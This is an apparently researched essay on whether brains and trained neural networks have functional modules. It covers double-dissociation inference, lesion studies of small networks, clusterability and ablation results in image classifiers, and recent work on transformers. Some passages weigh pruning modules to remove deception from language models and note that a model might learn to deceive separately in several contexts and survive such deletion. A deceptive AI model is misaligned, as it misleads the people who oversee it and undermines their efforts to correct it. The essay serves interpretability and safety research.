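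Methods that maximise Q may also be too narrow, because they find only groups with strong internal connections. Stochastic blockmodels are more flexible and can also find a central core with many links to a sparse periphery. Betzel reports that structure and function match more closely when such arrangements are allowed. The groups found in correlated activity change with the task, too. Demanding tasks strengthen the links between modules, so the brain can look less modular during them than at rest.

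### The case against strong localization

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject the idea of a separate language network. They call the localizer circular because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test the same regions for selectivity. They also object to averaging over tens of thousands of voxels. When researchers examine aspects of language individually, such as different forms of syntax, they find responses across the whole brain. Drijvers, Small and Skipper ask whether someone could cut out a self-contained language network, put it in a vat, feed it text and expect it to understand.

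The circularity objection seems weak, because Fedorenko and colleagues use one part of the data to find the network and another to measure its responses. The areas they found respond less strongly to music and arithmetic than to language, which the localizer did not guarantee. Shain's study also found the network without comparing sentences with nonsense. The objection to averaging is stronger, because a patch of a million neurons can respond more to language on average while many of its neurons do other things. As for the vat, Fedorenko and colleagues agree that using language in real life requires several other networks.

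Another critic, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, argues more broadly that regions and functions have a many-to-many relationship, in which each region contributes to several functions and each function depends on several regions. Michael Anderson's 2010 theory of neural reuse offers an evolutionary explanation. On this theory, new abilities mostly reuse circuits that already serve older ones, so abilities differ in the combination of regions they use.

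Anderson's evidence included surveys of imaging studies, which showed typical regions taking part in many kinds of task. Such surveys combine results from different people and often use large anatomical regions. They can therefore make two specialized neighbouring regions look like one general-purpose region, as in Broca's area. This makes the surveys less decisive as evidence for neural reuse, but it doesn't refute the theory.

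Recordings from single neurons avoid that problem. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, published recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice. Twelve laboratories used 699 probes to cover 279 brain areas, and all the mice did the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre for a reward. For stretches of the session the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse could make a good guess about the side when the pattern was hard to see.

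Signals about the pattern appeared first in the brain's visual areas, as we would expect if functions are localized. Activity then built up in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also carried signals about the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were widespread too.

This is strong evidence against the idea that only a few areas carry information about an action, but weaker evidence about which areas the action needs. An area may only receive signals about a movement that other areas have planned, and the mouse might turn the wheel just as well without that area. If signals were similarly widespread in an artificial network, a behavior would be easy to monitor from almost any group of neurons, but it would be much harder to work out which group to remove to stop it.

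### How far does the comparison with artificial networks go?

Brains may have specialized regions for reasons that don't apply to trained networks. Long nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, so it helps if neurons that exchange a lot of information are close together. Betzel lists shorter wiring among the advantages of a modular brain. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that standard artificial networks gain nothing by keeping connections short. In a fully connected layer, a neuron has no nearer or farther neighbours in the next layer. This removes one reason to expect structural modules in these networks, but their neurons may still specialize in different tasks.

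The need to save energy is more directly relevant to that division. According to Han and colleagues, neural activity uses roughly 20% of the human body's energy. A brain saves energy when only a few of its neurons are active at a time, and one way to keep the rest inactive is to use different neurons for different kinds of task. A standard transformer does the same amount of calculation whether a neuron's activation is large or zero, and its training goal doesn't penalise activity. Han and colleagues nevertheless found largely separate groups of neurons for their four domains, so saving energy can't be the only route to specialization.

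Brains also start with more structure. Kanwisher cites baby monkeys that could distinguish faces after up to two years without seeing one, and studies in which identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in how well they recognised faces. Genes seem to play a large part in setting up the face system. An ordinary artificial network starts with random weights and has to learn everything about faces from its training data. The visual word form area is a closer parallel to such a network because it becomes specialized through learning, but the children in Saygin's study already had distinctive wiring before they learned to read.

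Evolution may favour modules for reasons that don't apply to training a neural network. Betzel notes that modularity limits how far the effects of an injury spread, and that it can make a brain easier for evolution to improve. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together and doesn't normally injure it. Dropout comes closest to injury, but Lange and colleagues linked it to neurons that nearly duplicate each other rather than to a division of labour.

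These differences led to a dispute over the original opening of Ngo's post. He had written that people should expect to understand large neural networks in roughly the same ways as brains, unless they had specific reasons not to. One commenter defended this, saying that artificial networks are inspired by brains, learn over time and spread information over many neurons. He argued that they have far more in common with brains than with other machine-learning methods such as support vector machines, which sort data by drawing a boundary between categories.

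Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, was not convinced that these similarities justified treating brains as the default. A network could resemble a brain more than a support vector machine and still need to be understood in a way that suits neither. Another objection in the discussion was that the claim depended mostly on its "unless" clause, since one could say much the same about houses.

Ngo replied that beliefs about brains should be the main starting point for beliefs about artificial networks, just as a forecaster starts from the base rate (how often similar events have happened) and then adjusts for what is known about the case at hand. He still believed the original version of the opening after softening it, but he didn't think it was worth defending there.

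His analogy is reasonable, but a base rate normally comes from many independent cases. Human brains are not independent, since they share genes, ancestors and a way of growing. They are closer to a single precedent, which a forecaster should readily give up when better evidence arrives. Such evidence is relatively easy to get for artificial networks, because researchers can read every weight and switch off any neuron.

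## Does selective damage show that a system has modules?

Switching off neurons is useful only if the damage reveals how the network is organised. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain injury, have long argued about what such damage shows. Their favourite evidence for separate modules is the double dissociation, in which one patient can do task A but not task B and another can do B but not A. Researchers now look for the same pattern when they ablate neurons in image networks and language models.

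Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients who had trouble reading aloud after brain damage. CAV could read 55% of abstract words (like "loss") but only 36% of concrete ones (like "rope"). PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. These opposite patterns suggest but do not prove that the brain has separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

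### The inference and its premises

That conclusion depends on four assumptions, most of which Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, and Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, spell out:

1. The mind consists of fairly independent components.
2. All healthy adults have the same components, so CAV and PW had the same ones before their injuries.
3. Damage can weaken or remove a component, but it doesn't create new ones or reorganise the rest.
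4. A patient's performance reflects the surviving components, and not some trick for getting round the problem.

If all four hold, the simplest explanation is that CAV's injury damaged a component needed only for concrete words, and PW's damaged one needed only for abstract words.

The first premise already assumes that the mind has modules of some kind, so the inference can help researchers work out which modules a system has, but not whether it has any. Artificial networks meet the second and third premises more easily than patients do, because researchers can damage exact copies of one network and keep the remaining weights fixed afterwards.

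Even when the inference works, it shows only that two abilities differ in some component, and they may still share most of their machinery. Bullinaria and Chater note that short-term and long-term memory could share a huge number of modules and differ in just two. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, makes the same point with allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another the reverse, yet people digest both foods with the same system, apart from a few chemical details. In module pruning, removing a small specific component might be enough to disable an ability. But most of the machinery behind the ability would remain, which might make it easy to relearn.

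### Why one patient is not enough

A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one task may be harder than the other. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that allows walking but not running, because running puts more strain on the same knee. If PW were the only patient, we could say that abstract words are harder, so any damage to a single reading system affects them first. But CAV did worse on concrete words, which makes this explanation much less plausible.

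Davies describes how a second patient changed theories of memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. In the dominant theory of the 1960s, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM fitted this theory, since he might have lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington told her colleague Tim Shallice about KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Shallice replied that this was theoretically impossible. He and Warrington later published the case, which moved opinion towards theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

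Even if one patient does better on task A and another does better on task B, both tasks may depend on the same system. Suppose they do, and that performance on A holds up under mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while performance on B declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might then score 90% on A and 70% on B, and a patient with severe damage might score 10% on A and 30% on B.

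Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other on each task. In the invented example, the patient with mild damage does better on both tasks. If each patient does better than the other on one task, different amounts of damage to a single resource can't explain the pattern. CAV and PW meet this condition, since CAV read more abstract words than PW (55% against 13%) and PW read more concrete words than CAV (67% against 36%).

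### Plaut's reading network

In 1993 Plaut and Shallice trained a network to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. In 1995 Plaut used the network to argue that double dissociations can arise without modules.

Half the words are concrete and half abstract, in pairs that look alike, such as TART and TACT. The letters of a word activate ten intermediate neurons, which activate some of 98 neurons that stand for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "relates to money". This direct pathway produces a rough version of the meaning. Ten "clean-up" neurons then exchange signals with the meaning neurons, refining the pattern over several steps until it settles. A further set of neurons turns the meaning into sounds. No part of the network is reserved for concrete or abstract words.

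The trained network read every word correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections, repeating each kind of damage 50 times with different random choices. On average, damage to the two pathways had opposite effects:

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate neurons | 52.7% | 25.4% |
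| 70% of those from meaning neurons to clean-up neurons | 28.4% | 42.7% |

These results also pass Shallice's test, so a neuropsychologist who saw only the scores might infer separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

The difference arises because concrete words had more semantic features in this network than abstract words, an average of 18.2 compared with 4.7. Plaut and Shallice chose these numbers on the assumption that people have more to say about a rope than about a loss. A concrete word activates many meaning neurons, which send strong signals to the clean-up neurons. The clean-up loop can then repair the meaning even when a damaged direct pathway has produced a poor first version of it. An abstract word activates too few meaning neurons for the loop to help much, so it depends on the direct pathway. When severe damage disables the loop, the network loses the support it needs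 for concrete words but can still get many abstract words right.

Activity in the undamaged network supports this account. Concrete words drove most clean-up neurons close to 0 or 1, whereas abstract words left them near 0.5, which suggests that the clean-up loop did little for abstract words. But Plaut and Shallice had also expected abstract words to have better-organised meanings than concrete ones before clean-up, and they found the reverse. The network shows that a system without separate parts for the two kinds of word can produce the pattern seen in CAV and PW. It doesn't show that CAV and PW had this kind of damage, since its designers chose the features.

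Bullinaria doesn't accept it as a counterexample to the link between double dissociations and modules. The two pathways contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so he finds it unsurprising that damaging them has opposite effects. He thinks the only disagreement is whether to call the two damaged places modules. He calls himself a cynic and suggests that researchers avoid the word.

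For interpretability, though, the dispute is about more than terminology. The damage correctly revealed a division of labour, but a researcher who named each part after the task impaired by damaging it would have named both parts wrongly. The clean-up loop, for example, is a good candidate for a functional module, but it refines meanings rather than reading concrete words.

Bullinaria's reply also leaves out the variation between individual lesions. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to either pathway in Plaut's network usually caused the deficit in the table but occasionally caused the opposite one. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up neurons and with direct connections among the meaning neurons. They trained ten networks and damaged ten copies of each. When they removed connections between letters and meanings, most copies did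 worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning neurons almost always hurt performance on concrete words more. This replicates the effect only partially, and by a lenient standard, because they counted a single copy with a relatively larger error on one kind of word as half of a double dissociation.

### Opposite deficits by chance

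Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, produced opposite deficits without aiming the damage at different pathways. Their network had one hidden layer of 200 neurons and learned to form plurals and past tenses. It used the same neurons for regular words such as "house" and irregular ones such as "mouse".

Juola and Plunkett damaged 1,065 copies of one trained network, removing a random 3% of the connections from each. Scores on each kind of word formed a rough bell curve, with moderate losses in most copies and very small or very large losses in a few. A copy's scores on two kinds of word were only partly correlated, so some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Picking one copy from each extreme would produce an apparent double dissociation.

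Juola and Plunkett argue that this could happen with patients too. Most people with head injuries don't have a very interesting pattern of symptoms, and the ones who appear in journals tend to be unusual. Published cases might therefore come mainly from the tails of the distribution.

Some of the variation in this experiment reflects small numbers. There were only 26 irregular nouns, and the undamaged network got 20 right, so each noun was worth five percentage points of the normalised score. A larger study by Plunkett and Bandelow in 2006, which Davies discusses, gives a better idea of how often strong effects occur. They counted an ability as spared at 95% or more of its undamaged level and as impaired at 50% or less. Out of 13,720 random lesions, 126 impaired irregular verbs and spared regular ones, and only one did the opposite. Two lesions picked at random would form a double dissociation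 about 1.3 times in a million, but a researcher who searches all 13,720 will find one.

Bullinaria and Chater reply to this kind of demonstration that strong opposite effects are mostly accidents of small networks. In 1993 they had found such effects in their own network, which had 16 hidden neurons. They trained it to copy a row of eight ones and zeros, but to flip the last three digits whenever the first four were all the same. Removing one connection caused errors on 50% of these exceptions but only 0.4% of the ordinary rows. Removing a different connection caused errors on 41.5% of the ordinary rows and none of the exceptions. Neither connection had an identifiable job of its own, and removing either one had a large effect because the network was so small.

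Bullinaria reports that only a single dissociation remained in larger networks, where exceptions were more fragile than regular items. Networks learn regular items sooner and more securely because training on one helps with others, so damage destroys them later. For example, training a reading network on "dint" also makes it better at "tint", while training it on "pint" makes it worse at "tint". Plunkett and Bandelow's ratio of 126 to 1 is consistent with this.

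A network is large enough for this purpose when no single neuron matters much. Each output neuron adds up contributions from many hidden neurons. In a network with 30 hidden neurons, Bullinaria found many contributions that were bigger than the whole sum, because others cancelled them out. Removing one of these could change the answer completely. With 100 hidden neurons, he found very few such contributions. He concludes that avoiding this problem may take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of neurons for the task. Large language models have far more neurons than any of these networks, which should help, but a particular behaviour could still depend heavily on a few neurons.

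Bullinaria went on to show that size isn't a complete answer. He trained a network with 100 hidden neurons and showed it the irregular items about 30 times as often as the regular ones. Frequency protects an item from damage just as regularity does, so the two advantages nearly cancelled out. Mild damage then mostly hurt regular items, and severe damage mostly hurt irregular ones. By removing neurons in one case and connections in another, in different amounts, he could get a double dissociation that passed Shallice's test. He had to balance frequency and regularity carefully, but language has a similar balance, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

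### Evidence rather than proof

Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, thought that a double dissociation provided conclusive proof of separate functions. Davies rejects this, and doubts that many neuropsychologists really believe it. He treats a double dissociation like any other scientific evidence, which supports the theory that explains it best. His version of the argument uses Bayes' theorem:

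P(two | D) / P(one | D) = P(D | two) / P(D | one) × P(two) / P(one)

Suppose we initially think two tasks are four times as likely to share a system as to have separate ones. If a double dissociation is ten times as probable with separate systems as with a shared one, finding a double dissociation changes the odds of separate systems to a shared system from 1:4 to 10:4. If it is only twice as probable, the odds become 2:4, and a shared system is still more likely.

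Nobody knows these probabilities for a human brain, but researchers can estimate them for an artificial network. Davies suggests repeating Plunkett and Bandelow's random lesions in a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs. If double dissociations turned out to be much more common there, finding one would be good evidence for separate routes. He also agrees with Plunkett and Bandelow that opposite deficits are stronger evidence when the damage is in different places. Researchers can easily check this in a network because they know exactly what they removed.

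Another way to test the method is to try it on a machine people already understand. Chater and Ganis (1991) did this with a simple electrical system in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*. In the best-known example, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked after each removal whether the chip could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

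Some transistors seemed to be specific to one game. Without certain transistors, for example, the chip could run the other two games but not Donkey Kong. Yet the chip has no part for Donkey Kong, because the games are software and the transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, such as adding numbers. The games depend on these operations in different ways. With thirty games instead of three, many of the "Donkey Kong transistors" would probably have mattered for other games as well.

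### What a sound ablation study needs

Suppose researchers ablate fifty neurons in a language model, and its arithmetic score falls from 90% to 40% while its translation score falls only from 90% to 85%. Juola and Plunkett's bell curve shows why they should also ablate many random groups of fifty neurons, preferably from the same layers. If 300 out of 1,000 random groups harm arithmetic this selectively, the original group isn't special. If none does, chance is a poor explanation. The researchers should also choose the fifty neurons using one set of questions and measure the damage on another, so that they don't pick a group that looks selective only by chance on the first set.

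The two tasks should be equally easy to disrupt, which is a stricter requirement than equal scores before the damage. Plaut's network read both kinds of word perfectly, but one task can have far more margin for error than another even when both scores are perfect. Researchers can address this by choosing versions of the tasks on which performance declines at the same rate when they ablate random neurons. They should also vary the amount of damage, because Bullinaria's network showed opposite deficits at different levels.

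The frequency of items in the training data can also affect which ones damage hurts most. Bullinaria describes a study by Virginia Marchman in which damage hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones, apparently the opposite of his own finding. Her training data included the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. He reproduced the reversal by changing the frequencies in his own network's training data, so he regards her result as an effect of frequency, not of regularity.

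Both halves of a double dissociation should come from the same kind of ablation, because different kinds of impairment can produce opposite deficits in a single system. McClelland and Lupyan demonstrate this in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. They trained one type of network to form past tenses and impaired its learning in two ways. When they removed 80% of the connections before training, the network got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular verbs right. When they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending in 60% of cases during training, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular verbs right.

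Researchers should then repeat the whole experiment with another method, such as setting activations to their average instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is normally around 5, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers because they have rarely received such an input, not because they depend on the neuron's information. A result that appears with both methods is less likely to be a side effect of either.

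If a network can still do a task after some neurons are ablated, that doesn't prove that those neurons normally play no part in it. In Chater's example, someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write well on a blackboard, although both tasks normally use the right hand. Other neurons in a network might take over in the same way. This matters less to someone who only wants to remove an ability than to someone who wants to know how the network normally works.

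Finally, researchers need many pairs of tasks, chosen to separate rival explanations. In Plaut's network, the useful comparison would have been between concrete words with few features and abstract words with many. If damage to the clean-up loop hurt performance on the abstract words, the loop could not be a module for concreteness. The analysis also has to allow for chance results, because twenty tasks form 190 pairs, and nine or ten of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

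If ablating a group of neurons stops a model from lying but leaves its honest answers intact, the group might be responsible for deception. But it might instead represent other people's beliefs, which teaching also requires, or invented events, which writing fiction also requires. Researchers could test whether the ablated model can still teach and write fiction.

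## Do trained networks contain densely connected groups with functions of their own?

The first two links of Ngo's argument are that ordinary training produces structural modules and that these modules have functions. Filan and colleagues tested the first link on image classifiers in 2021, and five of the six researchers went on to test the second the same year. The networks they studied are tiny compared with today's language models, so the results are early evidence about what training can produce and may not apply to larger systems.

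### How clusterable are ordinary networks?

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They then kept training them while gradually pruning 90% of the weights, because pressure to have few connections may be what makes animal brains modular. They also tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and counted each filter's output as one neuron. Some were large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs.

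Here are some of the n-cuts for 12 groups, with the averages for 50 shuffled copies of each network (100 for the ImageNet networks):

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Share of weight leaving a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| MLP, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| MLP, digits, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% |
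| VGG (mid-sized convolutional), small photos, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% |

The last column is the n-cut divided by 12.

Every MLP in the table had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Pruning lowered the copies' n-cuts almost as much as the networks' own, so most of its effect came from the networks having fewer connections. Dropout tripled the gap between the pruned networks and their copies, from 0.3 to 0.9. This was unexpected, since dropout encourages each neuron to rely on many others. Some of that gap may reflect the redundancy that Lange and colleagues linked to dropout.

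But after pruning, the small convolutional networks and the MLPs trained with a penalty on the absolute size of their weights were less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The pruned MLPs had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their copies averaged 2.72. Each ImageNet network had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 copies, but for ResNet-50 the difference was only 0.06, so its low n-cut must come mostly from its architecture and the sizes of its weights.

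The results for MLPs also depend on the number of groups. They held with 4, 7 or 10, but when Filan and colleagues divided pruned MLPs into two groups, none was significantly more clusterable than its copies.

A reader of Ngo's post complained that these scores were hard to interpret and asked whether a fall in n-cut from about 11 to 8 was significant. If we divide neurons into 12 equal groups at random, about eleven twelfths of each group's connection weight will go to other groups, so the n-cut will be about 11. At an n-cut of 8, the average share is two thirds. This drop is real and can be far larger than the variation among shuffled copies, but a group with two thirds of its connection weight going to other groups does not look much like a separate module.

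*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of the study, concedes that the trained networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a later workshop paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues that combines the two studies, calls image classifiers "often highly clusterable". The earlier description fits the MLPs better.

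### Does clusterability come from separate sub-tasks?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were unrelated and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies in the first version and 0.11 below it in the second. They had predicted that the gap would be larger in the first version. With pictures of clothing, however, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, a much smaller difference between versions.

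They also trained networks on a mixture of digit images and pictures of vertical lines to count. If separate regions had specialized in each kind of image, these networks should have had a lower n-cut than networks trained on either kind alone. Instead, their n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

The best reason for caution is that networks trained on pure noise can also become clusterable. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorised every label, and each of the ten became more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, to about the same degree as networks that had learned digits. So clusterability comes from learning, not from adjusting the weights alone. But random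 labels on random pixels have no sub-tasks that a person could name, so a low n-cut can't show that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

### What do the clusters do?

Someone has to ablate the clusters to find out. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for several kinds of image classifier:

1. They built a graph of the network's neurons, taking the strength of each connection either from the weights or from how closely two neurons' activity correlated across images.
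2. They used spectral clustering to divide the graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet networks.
3. They split each cluster by layer, because neurons at different depths tend to represent different things.
4. For each resulting group, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
5. They ablated every group, measured the loss of accuracy, and ranked the real group against the 19 random ones.

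They then combined the ranks into a Fisher statistic, the average of −ln(p) over all the groups in a network. Here p is a group's percentile, which is low if the group did more damage than most of the random groups it was compared with. If a group did more damage than all 19 random groups, its p is 0.025 and its −ln(p) is 3.69. If it did less damage than all 19, its −ln(p) is only 0.03. The statistic would be about 0.98 if clustering were no better than picking neurons at random.

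A few outstanding groups can raise the statistic well above chance even when most groups are unusually unimportant. For example, if four groups out of ten are more important than all the random groups they are compared with, and the other six are less important than all of theirs, the statistic is 1.49.

Clusters from the weights of VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, scored 2.54 for importance, compared with 2.13 for MLPs and 1.42 for ResNet-18. Removing the average cluster from VGG-16 did about 50% more damage than removing a random group. In a smaller VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the importance score was 1.50, but removing the average cluster did only about half as much damage as removing a random group. Clustering found some groups that were very important to this network's performance, along with many that mattered little.

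A group can be important without being specialized, since damage to it might harm accuracy equally on all classes, such as different kinds of animal or vehicle. Hod and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy each class lost when a group was ablated, and took the difference between the largest and smallest losses. VGG-16's clusters scored 0.49 on this test, far below chance. Ablating them did more damage than ablating random neurons but spread the damage more evenly across classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were an exception, scoring 2.12, though even there the average group was less class-specific than a random one.

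The groups did have something in common, however. Hod and colleagues used an optimisation method to create, for each group, an image that excited its neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can excite a whole group, the neurons in that group probably detect related features. VGG-16's weight-based groups scored 1.72 on this test, although on average they responded only about 9% more strongly than random groups. The effects were much larger in the CIFAR-10 networks when neurons were grouped by correlated activity, but that is partly circular, because neurons that are active together should be easy to excite together. The weight-based result is smaller but more informative, because the grouping used no information about activity.

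For example, a group that detected a certain texture would pass the feature test but fail the class test, because many kinds of object share textures. It would have a function, but that function wouldn't match any of the categories people trained the network to recognize. Ngo's third link could fail in the same way in a language model.

The groups' role was easy to see in one simple case. In MLPs that added two digits placed side by side in an image, nearly all the first-layer groups responded mainly to one half of the image, much more so than random groups did.

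Clusters from weights were about as important and coherent as clusters from activity, which favours Ngo's approach. In brain research, by contrast, correlated activity has been the better guide to function. Hod and colleagues also cite the similarity between the two kinds of cluster as evidence that redundancy isn't the whole explanation, because clustering by activity should be better at grouping neurons that duplicate one another. Still, they present their method as a way to find groups worth investigating, since it doesn't identify what any group does.

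### Tasks with known parts

Nobody knows which sub-tasks a photograph classifier ought to have, so it's hard to say whether clustering has missed any. *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) avoids this problem by building tasks from known sub-tasks. In the simplest task, a network receives four inputs, each a one or a zero, and gives four outputs. The first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs, so the ideal network would be two separate networks side by side.

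Ordinary training didn't reliably produce this structure. Patil and colleagues measured the strength of every path from an input to an output by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along it. The paths that the task needed were stronger than the others in networks with one hidden layer, but they found no reliable difference in networks with two or three.

Yet these networks gave the right answer in every case, so the irrelevant inputs can't have changed the outputs. Their effects must have cancelled out or stopped at neurons that stayed inactive. The sizes of the weights don't show this. Filan and colleagues' graph also uses absolute weights, so it could make two parts of a network look connected when neither affects the other's answers.

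Patil and colleagues heavily pruned networks trained to identify two digits in two images. They first removed the least important neurons and then the weakest connections, retraining each time, until they couldn't remove any more without losing accuracy. In 33 of 36 trials, this left two completely separate modules, one for each digit.

In a harder task, the network had to calculate three further outputs from the two digits. The method usually found the three output modules, and in deeper networks it also found the two modules that read the digits. It mostly failed in the middle layers, where it often put all the neurons into one module. In another test, the modules it found depended on how many layers the network had.

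Patil and colleagues describe this as uncovering the structure of the task, and the method does that well on simple problems. It provides weaker evidence about the original network, because repeated pruning and retraining may create modules that weren't there before.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from function instead. They objected that clustering by connections doesn't show what a group does, and that neurons may be the wrong units, since two tasks can use the same neurons but different weights. They froze the weights of a trained network, gave each weight an on-off switch, and trained the switches on one sub-task, with a penalty for every weight that stayed on. The weights still on after this training were the functional module for that sub-task.

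They looked for two properties. A modular network should use different weights for different functions, and the same weights whenever it performs the same function. To test for the first property, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input specifying which operation to perform. In the hidden layers, the two operations shared relatively few weights, so the networks had specialized to some degree.

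To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to calculate two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks learned addition separately for each sum, whereas an engineer would build one adder and use it for both. When the researchers removed the weights for the first sum from a simple feedforward network, it got 20% of first sums and 94% of second sums right. When they removed the weights for the second sum, it got 92% of first sums and 21% of second sums right.

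This is a clear double dissociation, but it would mislead anyone who expected each module to have a different function. It is also a problem for module pruning, because if a language model learned to deceive separately in several contexts, deleting the module active in one context could leave the model able to deceive in the others.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse parts because sending information to a shared part is hard. In a standard network, the weights that move information also transform it, so the two pairs of numbers are unlikely to reach a shared adder in the same format. Their transformers also learned separate weights for particular combinations of commands that followed the same rules, although attention moves information between tokens and so might help.

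They also found that some weights in convolutional networks matter almost only for one class. When they removed the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network did much worse on aeroplanes but only slightly worse on other classes. It often misclassified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. These results don't contradict Hod and colleagues, because the weights for one class could be scattered across many clusters, in which case clustering the neurons wouldn't find them.

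### Do the results hold in larger models?

Hod and colleagues clustered the neurons of image classifiers by their weights and ablated each cluster. The natural next step would be to do the same with a large language model, and recent studies have done parts of this.

The closest study is Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which applied Filan and colleagues' method to the MLP blocks of DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs. Even before pruning, the blocks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, with an n-cut 0.27 lower on average. The gap doubled to 0.54 when Zhang pruned 70% of the weights and reached 1.03 at 90%. At 70%, the gap was only 0.33 when the copies kept the same connections and only the surviving weights were shuffled, so much of the increase came from which weights the pruning removed.

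Zhang then checked whether the model's computation had become more modular too. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small circuit that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class. If pruning had separated the functions, the circuits should have become smaller or overlapped less. The circuits contained 15% of the components on average in the original model. They were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in the pruned models and overlapped at least as much.

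When Zhang restored the pruned weights inside a class's circuit, most of the damage to that class disappeared, whereas restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped far less, so the circuits did contain weights that mattered to their classes. But the functions stayed as entangled as before, even though the structural score nearly quadrupled. Zhang didn't ablate the clusters themselves, so some of them could still have functions, but a better n-cut is not evidence of more separate functions.

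In language models, researchers have mostly grouped attention heads, the units that work side by side in an attention block. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links two of GPT-2's 144 heads if the analysis selects at least one of three channels between them. The main connected part of this graph, with 133 heads, divides into five communities with a Q of 0.283. This is only slightly above the Q of about 0.27 that a formula derived by Guimerà and colleagues gives for a random graph with the same number of points and links.

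GPT-2 has five known induction heads, which help it continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. All five fell into the same community in each of ten runs of the algorithm. Five heads picked at random would do so only about once in 440 tries. Heads at similar depths may group together anyway, so a fairer comparison would pick random heads from the same layers. Still, the algorithm grouped components with a known common function without reference to a task.

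Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, measured both weights and activity for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the structural connection between two heads by how strongly the earlier head's output matches what the later one reads from the residual stream. However, they grouped heads into communities by correlated activity, so the communities are not structural modules. The communities partly matched sets of four heads that share some weights by design. On average, 79.5% of a set fell into one community, compared with 68.5% by chance. This shows that the method can recover modularity built into the architecture, but it provides little evidence about modules that emerge in training.

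Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked directly for human cognitive categories. They pruned three Llama-type models separately for 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much survived of each weight matrix, which contains millions of weights. They had ChatGPT judge which skills the questions required, then linked matrices that supported similar skills. The communities of matrices had distinct mixtures of skills, but the skills did not group by cognitive function, such as memory or language.

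They then retrained only the community that matched a set of skills. This gave no clear advantage in accuracy over retraining a random selection of matrices of the same size, and retraining everything worked best. The links in this study came from shared skills rather than connection strengths. A matrix is also a very coarse unit, so a small deception or language module could be hidden inside one.

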